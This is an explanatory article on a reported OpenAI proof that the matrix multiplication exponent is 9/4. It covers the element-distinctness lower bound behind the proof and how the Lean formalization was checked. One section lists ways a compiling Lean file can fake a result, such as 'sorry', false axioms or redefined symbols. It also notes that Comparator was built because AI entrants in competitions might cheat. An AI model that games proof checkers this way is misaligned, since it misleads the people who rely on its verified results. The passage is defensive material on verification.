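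A lower bound on ω therefore has to hold at every depth of nesting. Flattening gives such a bound because the rank of the table multiplies when tensors are nested. In the terms of Doğan and colleagues, flattening ranks are lower bounds on the asymptotic rank, which is the number of multiplications per level in the long run. Showing that even a small part of the extra factor in Bläser's or Landsberg's bound also multiplies at every level would have proved ω > 2, but nobody could do it.

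Lower bounds for general circuits had a similar weakness. For decades, the strongest ones for explicit polynomials came from a method Strassen published in 1973. These bounds exceed the number of variables by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the degree. The entries of a matrix product have degree 2, so the factor is constant for matrix multiplication.

### The steps of the contradiction

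The outline below follows the account by Maier.

1. Suppose that over some field an algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Its exponent might be 2.2, for example, or 2.2499.
2. Take a tensor network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Each of its nodes touches at most three bits.
3. Use the fast algorithm to replace the network with a cheaper one that performs the same test.
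4. Compress the new network in the same way, and repeat this as often as necessary.
5. Compare the result with the theorem on lists. For each bit of input, such networks cost at least a fixed power of the word length.
6. After enough rounds the cost is below this minimum, which is impossible. So the algorithm in step 1 does not exist.

The proof uses the assumed algorithm as a component and depends only on how many operations it takes, not on how it works. Any algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would therefore lead to the same contradiction, even one based on an idea that nobody has had yet. This is the main difference from the operational barrier of Amanov and colleagues, which also ends at 9/4 but applies only to algorithms built from a particular list of steps.

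Computer scientists often argue in this way that one problem is at least as hard as another, but they usually have to assume that the second problem is hard. Here, OpenAI proved that the second problem, testing lists with tensor networks, is hard, with the help of companion papers released on the same day.

### Networks whose nodes touch three bits

A tensor network is a graph whose nodes are small tensors and whose edges are shared indices. To evaluate it for a given input, one chooses a value for every inner edge, multiplies the matching entries from all the nodes, and sums these products over all possible choices. In OpenAI's proof, every edge carries one bit, so a node with three edges is a table of eight numbers. The network's complexity is its number of nodes.

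For a small example, take two words of two bits each, x₁x₂ and y₁y₂. They are different if the first bits differ or the second bits differ. Four nodes can test this, with three inner edges p, q and s:

- The first node touches x₁, y₁ and p. Its entry is 1 if p correctly records whether x₁ and y₁ differ, and 0 if not.
- The second node does the same for x₂, y₂ and q.
- The third node touches p, q and s. Its entry is 1 if s correctly records whether at least one of p and q is 1.
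- The last node touches only s. Its entry is 1 for s = 1 and 0 for s = 0.

For any two words, just one choice of p, q and s makes the first three entries all equal 1, and every other choice contributes 0 to the sum. The last node then makes the total 1 if the words differ and 0 if they are the same.

Each word in a longer list has to appear in several comparisons, so the network needs copying nodes. A copying node touches three bits and has the entry 1 if all three agree and 0 otherwise.

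The test above imitates an ordinary logic circuit, but tensor networks can do more, because their entries can be any numbers in the field and many nonzero terms may cancel in the sum. The theorem on lists has to rule out networks that need little computation because they use such cancellation, as well as those that work like circuits.

### Replacing triangles with copying nodes

Matrix multiplication can be written as a simple tensor network. The matrices A and B and their product C have entries A_ij, B_jk and C_ik. For 2×2 matrices, each index is one bit. In the network, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and each index connects the two corners that share it. So i connects A and C, j connects A and B, and k connects B and C. The tensor ⟨2,2,2⟩ consists of these three connections.

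A copying node instead connects the same three corners through one shared bit. Its tensor has a 1 in two cells, where all three bits are 0 and where all three are 1. This is the unit tensor ⟨2⟩, which represents two separate multiplications. Placing m copying nodes side by side gives 2^m separate multiplications.

An algorithm for matrix multiplication converts copying nodes into triangles, and ω is the exchange rate. The schoolbook method uses three copying nodes per triangle, one for each of the bits i, j and k. Every corner sees all three bits and ignores the one it doesn't need. Better algorithms use fewer. The rates are easiest to compare for four triangles, which together form the tensor for 16×16 matrices:

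| Method or bound | Multiplications for a factor of 16 in size | Copying nodes for four triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 4,096 | 12 |
| Strassen's method of 1969 | 2,401 | about 11.2 |
| True exponent, 9/4 | 512 | 9 |
| Lower bound from flattening | 256 | 8 |

The fraction in the last column for Strassen's method is an average over many triangles. The 9 is also a long-run rate, approachable only by converting huge numbers of triangles together. OpenAI's theorem means that nine copying nodes for every four triangles is the best possible rate.

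The corners also have to recombine their bits by forming weighted sums, as Strassen's scheme does with the blocks of A and B. Tensor rank doesn't include these sums, but each one requires nodes in a network of three-bit nodes, so an argument about network size has to include them.

### A price that behaves like a distance

OpenAI's manuscript assigns a price to tensors to determine when such replacements lower a network's price. Maier says this price behaves like a distance between the locations of shared indices.

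For matrix multiplication, the corners of the triangle are now the indices i, j and k, and its sides are the matrices. A_ij lies between i and j, and B_jk lies between j and k. If we join A and B and sum over j, the result lies between i and k. A network for the combined tensor needs no more than the two separate networks put together. This is like the triangle inequality for distances, where the direct path from i to k is never longer than the path through j.

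Any three distances between i, j and k that obey the triangle inequality fit a tripod, which has three arms running from a centre to i, j and k. The distance between two ends is the sum of their arms' lengths. The length of the arm at i is therefore half the sum of the distances from i to j and from i to k, minus half the distance from j to k. If the distances are 5 from i to j, 6 from i to k and 7 from j to k, the arms at i, j and k have lengths 2, 3 and 4.

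In OpenAI's proof the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4. A similar calculation appears on the side of the upper bound. The inequality that Zhou proved in October shows that, for positive numbers x, y and z,

ω(xy, xz, yz) ≤ (x + y + z)²/4.

We can think of x, y and z as the lengths of a tripod's three arms. When each length is 1, the left side is ω(1,1,1), the exponent for square matrices, and the right side is 3²/4 = 9/4. The arms then have a total length of 3, and any two ends are 2 apart along the arms, so 9/4 is the square of the ratio of these lengths, 3/2.

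Unequal arms give a worse bound for square matrices. With arms of 2, 1 and 1, the inequality becomes ω(2,2,1) ≤ 4²/4 = 4. Nesting this product with its two reordered versions gives square matrices with side n⁵ and a cost of about n¹², or an exponent of 12/5 = 2.4. In general, arms x, y and z lead in this way to

3(x + y + z)² / (4(xy + xz + yz)),

which is smallest when the arms are equal. So equal arms give the best square bound that this inequality can produce, and the November theorem shows that no other method can do better.

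Together with the lower bound, Strassen's duality theorem implies that at least one spectral point of the October proof assigns 2^(9/4) to ⟨2,2,2⟩ and 512 to ⟨16,16,16⟩. The rectangular upper bounds for nearly square matrices then force its value on every ⟨a,b,c⟩ to be (abc)^(3/4). On matrix products, this spectral point agrees with the function F that Amanov and colleagues used for their barrier.

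None of the previously known spectral points had this property, since any value above 4 for ⟨2,2,2⟩ would have proved ω > 2. Other spectral points must therefore exist.

### Sorting, table lookup and repeated compression

The compression begins with a network that checks a list for equal words by sorting it. Comparing every pair in a list of 1,024 words would take 523,776 comparisons. Sorting puts equal words next to each other, so the network then needs only 1,023 comparisons of neighbours.

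A sorting network sorts a list by a sequence of steps that each put two words in order. The sequence is the same for every list, so one can translate it into three-bit nodes. For 2^w words, the number of stages in the best sorting networks is proportional to w, and each word takes part in at most one step per stage. The whole test therefore uses at most a constant times w nodes per bit of input.

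The theorem on lists gives a lower bound on the same quantity. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an outside audit of the computer proof, applies the theorem to lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each. For all sufficiently large w, a network needs more than w^η nodes per bit of input, where η is some fixed positive number. The proof does not give the value of η.

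Sorting achieves w¹, and compression cannot lower this below w^η. Suppose, for example, that each round lowered the exponent of w by a tenth. The exponents would be 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, falling below 0.01 after 44 rounds. If η were 0.01, this would contradict the theorem. A smaller η would require more rounds, but still a fixed number. Each round may also introduce a constant factor, but these factors do not matter in the end because w can be as large as we like while the number of rounds stays the same.

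A theorem with an unknown η can lead to an exact value for ω because the tripod determines the exponent at which compression starts to work. The theorem on lists only has to guarantee that compression cannot continue forever. An algorithm with exponent 2.2499 might save much less per round than one with exponent 2.2, but repeating any fixed saving enough times leads to the contradiction.

This kind of repeated compression must fail at 9/4 itself. Otherwise, the existence of algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 would contradict the theorem on lists.

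The theorem also has to cover many lists at once, because fast matrix multiplication saves work only in bulk. A compression based on it might be useless for one list but effective for a large batch. A lower bound for a single list would not rule out a network that tests a thousand lists with much less than a thousand times the work needed for one. OpenAI's theorem rules this out, even for networks that share work between the lists.

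Most of the manuscript's 111 pages derive the compression from the geometric picture. According to Maier, the derivation uses sphere tensors, together with sorting and table lookup inside the networks. Table lookup means storing a list of answers in advance and retrieving the one at a given address. As a tensor, the table has one group of bits for the address and another for the answer. Each entry is 1 if its answer is the one stored at its address, and 0 otherwise. A large table involves many bits, so a network with three-bit nodes has to build it from smaller pieces.

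### Why the field makes no difference

Schönhage showed that the exponent ω depends only on the characteristic of the field the matrix entries come from. The characteristic is the number of 1s one has to add together to get 0, or zero if this never happens. The complex numbers have characteristic zero, and the integers modulo 2 have characteristic 2. Schönhage's result still allowed ω to have a different value for characteristic zero and for each prime characteristic.

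OpenAI's argument by contradiction works over each field separately. An algorithm over a given field, such as the integers modulo 2 or the complex numbers, compresses networks with entries in that field. The theorem on lists holds for networks over any field, so it rules out this compression in each case.

The networks for testing lists also exist over every field. Their nodes need only the entries 0 and 1, as in the example with two words. For a given input, at most one term in the sum is nonzero, and that term is 1, so it doesn't matter whether 1 + 1 equals 2 or 0. Evaluating the test also requires no division or roots of unity, which limited OpenAI's October proof to the complex numbers.

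### The minimum for each size

Any scheme for multiplying n×n matrices, even an approximate one, needs at least n^(9/4) multiplications at every fixed size n, by the nesting argument used above for rectangular matrices. A scheme for 3×3 matrices therefore needs at least 12, since 11 would imply ω ≤ 2.183, which is below 9/4.

This bound applies to bilinear schemes, which multiply a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B. Circuits can also multiply two entries of A, or mix entries of both matrices in one factor. Shmuel Winograd found in 1968 that such products can help. His method uses the identity

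x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

If the x's come from a row of A and the y's from a column of B, the left side is part of an entry of the product. The right side has three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column, so we can compute each once and reuse it for many entries. For even n, computing the whole product this way takes n³/2 + n² multiplications, about half as many as the schoolbook method for large n.

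No trick of this kind can save more than a factor of 2. To see why, replace A by A + αU and B by B + βV, where α and β are formal symbols with α² = β² = 0. Then

(A + αU)(B + βV) = AB + αUB + βAV + αβUV.

The part with αβ is the matrix product UV, so we can treat A and B as fixed and count the products of U-entries and V-entries that a circuit for matrix multiplication creates in this part.

Chen uses this method in his work on checking matrix products. Every intermediate value in the circuit has the form c₀ + c₁α + c₂β + c₃αβ, where c₁ is a weighted sum of entries of U and c₂ is a weighted sum of entries of V. If we multiply it by another such value, with coefficients d₀ to d₃, the part with αβ is

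c₀d₃ + d₀c₃ + c₁d₂ + c₂d₁.

Since c₀ and d₀ are constants, the first two terms only rescale what the circuit has already computed. The last two are new products, so a multiplication creates at most two bilinear products, while an addition creates none. A division also creates at most two, because if h = f/g, then f = h·g, and solving this equation for the αβ part of h involves only two new products.

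A circuit with M multiplications and divisions gives a bilinear scheme with at most 2M multiplications. This requires starting matrices A and B for which the circuit never divides by zero, and a small field can be enlarged to provide them. Therefore 2M is at least n^(9/4), which gives the bound in OpenAI's manuscript. For every n ≥ 2, a circuit for multiplying n×n matrices needs at least **n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up**. Additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants are not counted.

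The bound is weak for small matrices. At n = 2 it is 3, although 7 multiplications are necessary, and at n = 3 it is 6. Below n = 16 it is no better than the elementary bound n², and it exceeds 2.5n² only above n = 625, where n^(1/4) is 5. The stronger bound for bilinear schemes, which lacks the factor of 1/2, first exceeds 2.5n² at n = 40 and exceeds 3n² just above n = 81.

| n | 2.5n² | New minimum for circuits | New minimum for bilinear schemes |
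|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 640 | 256 | 512 |
| 100 | 25,000 | 15,812 | 31,623 |
| 625 | 976,562.5 | 976,563 | 1,953,125 |
| 10,000 | 250 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 trillion | 15.8 trillion | 31.6 trillion |

The second column shows only the leading term of Bläser's bound. The full bound also subtracts a multiple of n, which makes little difference at these sizes.

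## Why is it hard to check a list for repeats, and what does that show about circuits?

Checking a list for repeats is easy on an ordinary computer. A program can go through the list once and store each word at an address it computes from the word. If the same word is already there, the list has a repeat. This takes about one step per word on average.

A Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates, cannot jump to an address in this way because its wiring is the same for every input. It has to bring two equal words together wherever they are in the list. Sorting does this with about n log n gates for n bits of input. Until OpenAI's manuscript of November 24, nobody had proved that checking for repeats, a problem called element distinctness, needs more than a constant number of gates per input bit.

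Earlier lower bounds for element distinctness counted things other than circuit gates. Michael Ben-Or proved in 1983 that checking m real numbers for repeats takes at least about m log m steps if each step tests the sign of a simple polynomial in those numbers. That result does not cover circuits, which can work on single bits. Other lower bounds count how many times an algorithm must look up an item. *Elementary proofs of quantum lower bounds for element distinctness, k-sum and k-distinctness* (Ambainis, Kokainis and Vihrovs, 2026) gives a short proof that a quantum computer needs about m^(2/3) lookups, which is also enough. Reading the whole list takes only m lookups, so counting lookups can never give a lower bound above m.

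### The theorem on lists

The theorem in Section 2 of OpenAI's manuscript is about lists of 2^w words, each 2w bits long, so a list has n = 2w·2^w bits. For w = 10, the list has 1,024 words of 20 bits each, or 20,480 bits.

The word length keeps the problem from being trivial. With fewer than w bits per word, there would be fewer possible words than places in the list, so every list would contain a repeat. With 2w bits, the number of possible words is the square of the list's length, and a long random list contains a repeat about 39 percent of the time.

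The theorem says that for every field there is a number η > 0 with the following property. For all sufficiently large w, a tensor network that tests t such lists has more than

t · n · w^η

nodes, if each node touches at most three bits. For long lists w is close to log₂n, so the number of nodes per input bit grows at least like (log n)^η.

The theorem covers t lists at once because the proof of ω ≥ 9/4 compresses the networks using fast matrix multiplication, which saves work only when many vectors are multiplied together. For example, multiplying a typical n×n matrix of complex numbers by one vector takes about n² operations, so multiplying it by n vectors one at a time takes about n³. Multiplying it by all n vectors together is a matrix product, which takes only about n^2.25.

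Tensor networks are also a more powerful model than circuits. Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas (2022), in *Tensor Network Complexity of Multilinear Maps*, studied them as a general model of arithmetic computation that includes fast matrix multiplication and the fast Fourier transform. A network with k inner edges represents a sum of 2^k terms, but its complexity counts only the nodes, not the work of adding up the terms. For example, a network not much larger than a logical formula can represent the number of ways to make the formula true, although nobody knows a fast way to compute that number. A lower bound on the number of nodes has to hold even though this work isn't counted.

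### Why nobody knows η

OpenAI proves the theorem by contradiction. If no η worked, then for every η, however small, there would be arbitrarily large values of w for which some network tests its lists with at most w^η nodes per bit. OpenAI shows that this is impossible, so some η works, but the proof doesn't give its value.

The proof in the manuscript draws on two companion preprints. Go Check Yourself reports that the computer-checked version contains the whole argument and sets η = σ/15, where σ is another positive number without a known value. Finding η would require replacing the argument by contradiction with one that tracks how small these numbers get.

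Sorting uses a constant times w nodes per bit, so η is at most 1. The smallest circuit therefore has between n(log n)^η and n log n nodes, up to constant factors.

Or Zamir, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, said researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at the bound (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*).

### From tensor networks to logic gates

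A gate in a Boolean circuit takes two bits and outputs one, so it involves three bits. This makes a circuit easy to translate into a tensor network. Each gate becomes a node that checks the gate's output bit, as in the earlier example with two words, and the network's sum equals the circuit's answer.

For a circuit with n input bits and s gates, the network needs at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. After removing gates whose outputs go nowhere, one can count them as follows:

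- The gates themselves take s nodes.
- One node at the end gives the value 1 if the answer is "all different" and 0 if it is not.
- A bit that goes to k places needs k − 1 copying nodes. The gates have 2s inputs in all and the final node has one, so 2s + 1 copying nodes are enough.
- Input bits that no gate uses need a node to close them off, which adds at most n.

The theorem, with t = 1 and the integers modulo 2 as the field, says that this network has more than n·w^η nodes. Therefore

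s > (n·w^η − n − 2)/3.

So a circuit for element distinctness needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates. This bound grows faster than any constant times n, and it is the first such lower bound for an explicit problem on general Boolean circuits.

How long the lists must be before this formula beats the older bounds depends strongly on η. The best earlier bound for any explicit problem was about 4n gates. The new formula gives more than 4n once w^η exceeds 13:

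| If η were | The formula exceeds 4n from about |
|---|---|
| 1 | w = 13, or 8,192 words |
| 0.5 | w = 169, or more words than the Earth has atoms |
| 0.1 | w = 138 billion |
| 0.01 | w = 10¹¹¹ |

These values could be even higher because of the phrase "sufficiently large" in the theorem. The theorem therefore settles how the number of gates grows, but it gives no useful minimum for a circuit that anyone could build.

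### Half a century of linear lower bounds

Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by counting, that most Boolean functions need enormous circuits. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, but far fewer small circuits. For n = 20, there are 2^1,048,576 functions. Each gate computes one of 16 functions of two bits, which are inputs or outputs of earlier gates, so there are fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits with 30,000 gates. Almost every function of 20 bits therefore needs more than 30,000 gates.

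The counting argument does not identify any of these functions. Researchers wanted a lower bound for an explicit function, usually one in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (April 2026) pointed out that nobody could name a function in NP that needs even 10n gates.

These are the main records for circuits that may use all 16 kinds of gate:

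| When | Who | Gates per input bit, for large n |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Larry Stockmeyer; Wolfgang Paul | 2.5 |
| 1984 | Norbert Blum | 3 |
| 2016 | Find, Golovnev, Hirsch and Kulikov | 3.012 |
| 2021 | Li and Yang | 3.1 |
| 2026 | Mishra and Santhanam | 3.5, then 4 |

*Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cited the figure of 3.5 in October, and by November *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) could cite 4.

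The records come from gate elimination, a technique that Claus-Peter Schnorr introduced in the 1970s. It works by setting an input bit to 0 or 1 and counting the gates that become unnecessary. If the bit goes to two gates, for instance, each now depends on only one other bit, so one can remove both. If the remaining function is still of the same difficult kind, one repeats the step with the next bit. Removing two gates for each of about n bits proves a lower bound of about 2n gates.

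AND gates are easier to eliminate than XOR gates, which test whether two bits differ. Setting one input of an AND gate to 0 makes its output 0, which may simplify later gates too. An XOR gate with one fixed input still outputs the other bit or its opposite. This is why it matters so much which kinds of gate a circuit may use. A circuit of n − 1 XOR gates can tell whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. Schnorr showed that without XOR gates, the same task needs at least 3(n − 1) gates, as *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) recounts.

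Yianni and Allahyar's own theorem shows how much work a slightly better constant takes. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether one can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Most researchers expect 3-SAT to need exponentially large circuits. For the encoding Yianni and Allahyar chose, the elementary lower bound was only n − 1. They raised it to about 17n/7, or 2.43n, in these steps:

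1. Fix some bits of the encoding so that L bits stay free, where L is nearly n, and the remaining function is hard to simplify.
2. Give each XOR-type gate a weight of 7 and each AND-type gate a weight of 4.
3. Show that one can always fix a free bit in a way that lowers the total weight by at least 14, after a small correction for how the inputs connect to the gates. The total weight is therefore at least about 14L.
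4. Show by an algebraic argument that at least L − 1 gates are of the AND type. Raising their weight from 4 to 7 adds about 3L.
5. Every gate now has weight 7 and the total is at least about 17L, so there are at least about 17L/7 gates.

Each step in arguments like these removes a fixed number of gates, and there are at most n steps, so the resulting bound is always a constant times n. A superlinear bound requires the number of gates per input bit to grow without limit, and looking more closely at a few neighbouring gates does not show that it does.

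Researchers had more success with restricted circuits. A formula is a circuit in which each intermediate result may be used only once. A method that E. I. Nechiporuk published in 1966 shows that a formula for element distinctness needs almost n² gates. Suppose that in the list of 1,024 words with 20 bits each, all words but the last are fixed to different values. The formula then has to test whether the last word is one of those 1,023 values. There are about 2^11,700 possible sets of values, and each gives a different test. To produce that many tests, the formula has to use the bits of the last word at least a fixed fraction of 11,700 times in total. The same is true for each of the other words.

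This argument does not apply to general circuits, because one intermediate result can feed many gates. For example, a circuit can sort the list once and use the sorted list to test every word.

Researchers have proved lower bounds that exceed every power of n for circuits with a fixed number of layers and gates that may have any number of inputs. Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that strong enough lower bounds for three-layer circuits would imply a superlinear lower bound for circuits of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n. The known three-layer bounds are too weak for that. OpenAI's theorem covers circuits of two-input gates of any depth, so it gives the superlinear bound without relying on three-layer bounds.

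### How Zamir and Williams noticed the consequence

OpenAI used the theorem on lists as a step towards ω = 9/4 and did not announce a result about Boolean circuits. According to Go Check Yourself, however, Proposition 2.3 of OpenAI's manuscript describes the translation from circuits to networks.

WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026) reports that Zamir noticed on November 25, one day after the release, that the step implies a superlinear circuit bound. The same day, Daniel Weis wrote out a full derivation and checked it in Lean. New Scientist reported the discovery on December 4. In that article, Ryan Williams of MIT compared the question to a black hole for research since the early 1970s, and Zamir did not know whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the importance of the step. OpenAI did not reply to New Scientist.

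### What changes for P versus NP

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length n. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem in NP is also in P. Since a fast algorithm gives small circuits, finding a problem in NP whose smallest circuits grow faster than every fixed power of n would prove P ≠ NP.

Faisal reports that Zamir told New Scientist the chance of proving P ≠ NP might now be 5 percent, up from the 1 percent he had given it the day before. He meant the numbers as an illustration and stressed that a proof is still unlikely. Proving P ≠ NP in this way seemed hopeless while nobody could prove a bound larger than a constant times n, and the new bound removes that reason for pessimism.

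The lower bound of n(log n)^η is still very far from one that would separate P from NP. For long inputs, it is smaller than n^1.001. No lower bound for element distinctness can separate P from NP, since sorting solves the problem with about n log n gates.

The bound also doesn't carry over directly to 3-SAT. Yianni and Allahyar explain that one has to keep track of how long the input becomes when translating one problem into another. The straightforward way to write the search for a repeat as a 3-SAT formula takes at least on the order of n conditions, and naming the variables in each takes about log n bits, so the formula is at least about n log n bits long. Since η is at most 1, n(log n)^η gates is at most a constant times that length.

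Lower bounds for arithmetic circuits went much further in the same week. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes another OpenAI manuscript of November 24, which determines the minimum number of steps needed to compute the Fourier transform of N numbers. If each step forms a weighted sum of two values, that minimum is N·√(log N), up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm.

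On the same day, Anthropic published a proof that the permanent of an n×n matrix (the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus) needs arithmetic circuits larger than any power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this settles Valiant's algebraic version of P versus NP. It is harder to prove that Boolean circuits must be large, because they only have to give the right answer for zeros and ones. An arithmetic circuit for x² has to produce that exact polynomial, whereas a Boolean circuit can output x, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

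## What exactly has a computer checked?

OpenAI released its manuscript of November 24 together with a proof in Lean. The Lean proof covers the main theorem, ω = 9/4 over every field, for circuits that add, subtract and multiply. It does not cover the extension to circuits that also divide or the minimum number of multiplications for each fixed size n, which the manuscript treats only in prose.

### How Lean checks a proof

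A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, both written in a formal language. Authors rarely write out every step. Instead they call tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps, and Lean turns the result into one long expression that contains the full proof. A separate program, the kernel, then checks that every step in this expression follows a fixed set of logical rules. If a tactic or an AI model makes a mistake, the kernel therefore normally rejects the proof instead of accepting a false theorem.

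Some principles of ordinary mathematics do not follow from these rules, so Lean adds them as axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes three of them as standard and benign:

- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Quot.sound: when one groups objects into classes, related objects give the same class. This is how 1/2 and 2/4 can be the same number.
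- Classical.choice: if at least one object of some kind exists, one may pick one, even without a way to find it.

Lean's proofs by contradiction depend on the last of these. Go Check Yourself notes that this includes the proof behind the unknown number η in the theorem on lists.

Lean can list all the axioms that a theorem uses. The list matters because anyone can declare a new axiom, even a false one, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean warns about a "sorry" but still compiles the file, and the list includes it as an extra axiom.

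### How a false theorem can pass

A Lean file that compiles may still prove nothing of interest. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows this with six flawed files that compile. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one proves that 1 is a prime number.

| Flaw in the file | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| It declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms |
| It has "sorry" in place of a proof | The list of axioms |
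| It switches off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through a kernel again |
| It uses a number system whose only number is 0 | Reading the statement |
| It redefines the plus sign so that it adds an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| It leaves out the condition that a prime is at least 2 | Reading the definitions |

No program can detect the last three flaws, because the proofs are valid. They just prove something other than what a reader would expect.

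Honest authors make this kind of mistake too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that does not exclude 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

In OpenAI's October release, the formal statement sometimes covers less than the paper does. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. For Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. So for ω = 9/4, we need to look at the formal statement itself.

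### What Comparator adds

The Lean proof of ω = 9/4 and the files it depends on have more than 250,000 lines. Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, means that nobody has to read them all. It works with two files. The challenge file contains the definitions and the statement of the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The solution file contains the same statement with a real proof.

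As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool takes these steps:

1. Build both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the check.
2. Export the contents of both files to a plain format.
3. Compare the two statements, including every definition they use.
4. Check that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. Run the whole proof through the kernel again, and through a second checking program if the user wants one.

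If every step succeeds, the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge file, so a person has to read only that file. Redefining the plus sign, for example, would make step 3 fail unless the challenge file contained the same redefinition.

Lean's developers built Comparator for a series of mathematics competitions for AI models, in which entrants might try to cheat. The Lean Language Reference calls it the "gold standard" and recommends it for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

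### The formal statement of ω = 9/4

OpenAI published a challenge file for Comparator, and Maier found it short and readable. The statement has four parts:

- **Programs.** A program is a fixed list of steps. Each step introduces a constant or an input, or adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier values.
- **Cost.** Each operation costs one unit.
- **Correctness.** Every output must equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as a polynomial in the inputs.
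- **Exponent.** ω is the infimum of the achievable growth rates, which means the largest number that no achievable rate falls below.

The theorem is that this exponent equals 9/4 over every field. The Lean proof therefore covers both the upper and the lower bound.

By this way of counting, Strassen's scheme for 2×2 matrices costs 25 units and the schoolbook method 12.

To count as correct, a program must output the same polynomials as the matrix product, not just the same values. Over the integers modulo 2, for example, x²y and xy agree for all inputs but are different polynomials, so a program that outputs x²y where the matrix product has xy does not count. The theorem therefore does not cover methods that work only because the entries are zeros and ones.

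These definitions are much easier to check than those of some other theorems. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Nobody had reported checking all of them by November 12.

### Why leaving out division does no harm

The manuscript's main theorem allows circuits to use division, but the programs in the formal statement cannot. Division could in principle lower the exponent, but Maier points out that Strassen ruled this out for infinite fields in 1973 by showing how to remove divisions.

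The method resembles the earlier argument that a circuit can save at most a factor of 2 over a bilinear scheme. To multiply X and Y without dividing, choose fixed matrices A and B for which the program never divides by zero. Then follow the program on the inputs A + X and B + Y, but split every intermediate value f into a constant f₀, a part f₁ of degree 1 in the entries of X and Y, and a part f₂ of degree 2. Ignore all higher degrees. A division h = f/g then becomes

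- h₀ = f₀/g₀
- h₁ = (f₁ − h₀g₁)/g₀
- h₂ = (f₂ − h₀g₂ − h₁g₁)/g₀

The only divisor left is the constant g₀, so one can compute 1/g₀ in advance and multiply by it. The degree-2 part of the output is the desired product, XY.

Each division now takes eight operations, three for h₁ and five for h₂. Splitting a multiplication in the same way also takes eight, and an addition or subtraction takes two. So the program becomes at most about eight times as long, which does not change the exponent because eight is a constant factor.

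Over a finite field, suitable matrices A and B may not exist. For example, a program over the integers modulo 2 might divide by x² + x, which is 0 for both possible values of x. One can again enlarge the field, this time to an infinite one. The formal theorem also applies to the larger field, so a program with divisions cannot achieve an exponent below 9/4 over a finite field either.

### Other differences from the manuscript

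Go Check Yourself reports that OpenAI's documentation lists the lower bound for each fixed size, at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices, as not formalized. That bound follows from ω = 9/4 in about a page, using the nesting argument and the factor of 2 explained earlier, so it needs no part of the long compression argument beyond what Lean has checked.

The manuscript relies on two companion preprints for the theorem on lists, but the Lean code contains the whole argument, so an error in either preprint would not affect the formal theorem. The theorem and everything it depends on take up 309 files with 168,333 lines, about two thirds of the code.

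Lean checks only the code, so the 111-page manuscript could contain a mistake in its wording even if the theorem is correct. Such mistakes matter more for results without any code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the October release, quotes a warning in OpenAI's repository that some of the unformalized results "could have issues."

### The rebuild of December 5

When Maier wrote about the proof on November 30, nobody had publicly reported an independent run of Comparator. Maier had read the challenge file but had not built the code.

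On December 5, Go Check Yourself published the results of an outside rebuild. It used only OpenAI's Lean files and Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and ran none of OpenAI's build scripts. The proof of ω = 9/4 comprises 592 files, or modules, with 257,771 lines. After building them, the site ran the result through two checking programs:

- leanchecker, which uses Lean's own kernel, written in C++,
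- nanoda, a separately developed checker written in Rust.

Both accepted the proof. Nanoda checked 95,910 declarations (individual definitions, axioms and theorems). The proof uses only the three standard axioms and contains no "sorry".

The code is small enough for other people to repeat this. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 50 times as long, at 13 million lines. Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

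Go Check Yourself is a website with dozens of reports on other subjects, from number theory to physics. It is not an academic journal or a known research group. Its pages name their author only as Sonny, and its fact file links to a GitHub account called SonnyChecksIn. Readers can check its account of the rebuild, because it gives the exact versions of the code and digital fingerprints of the files.

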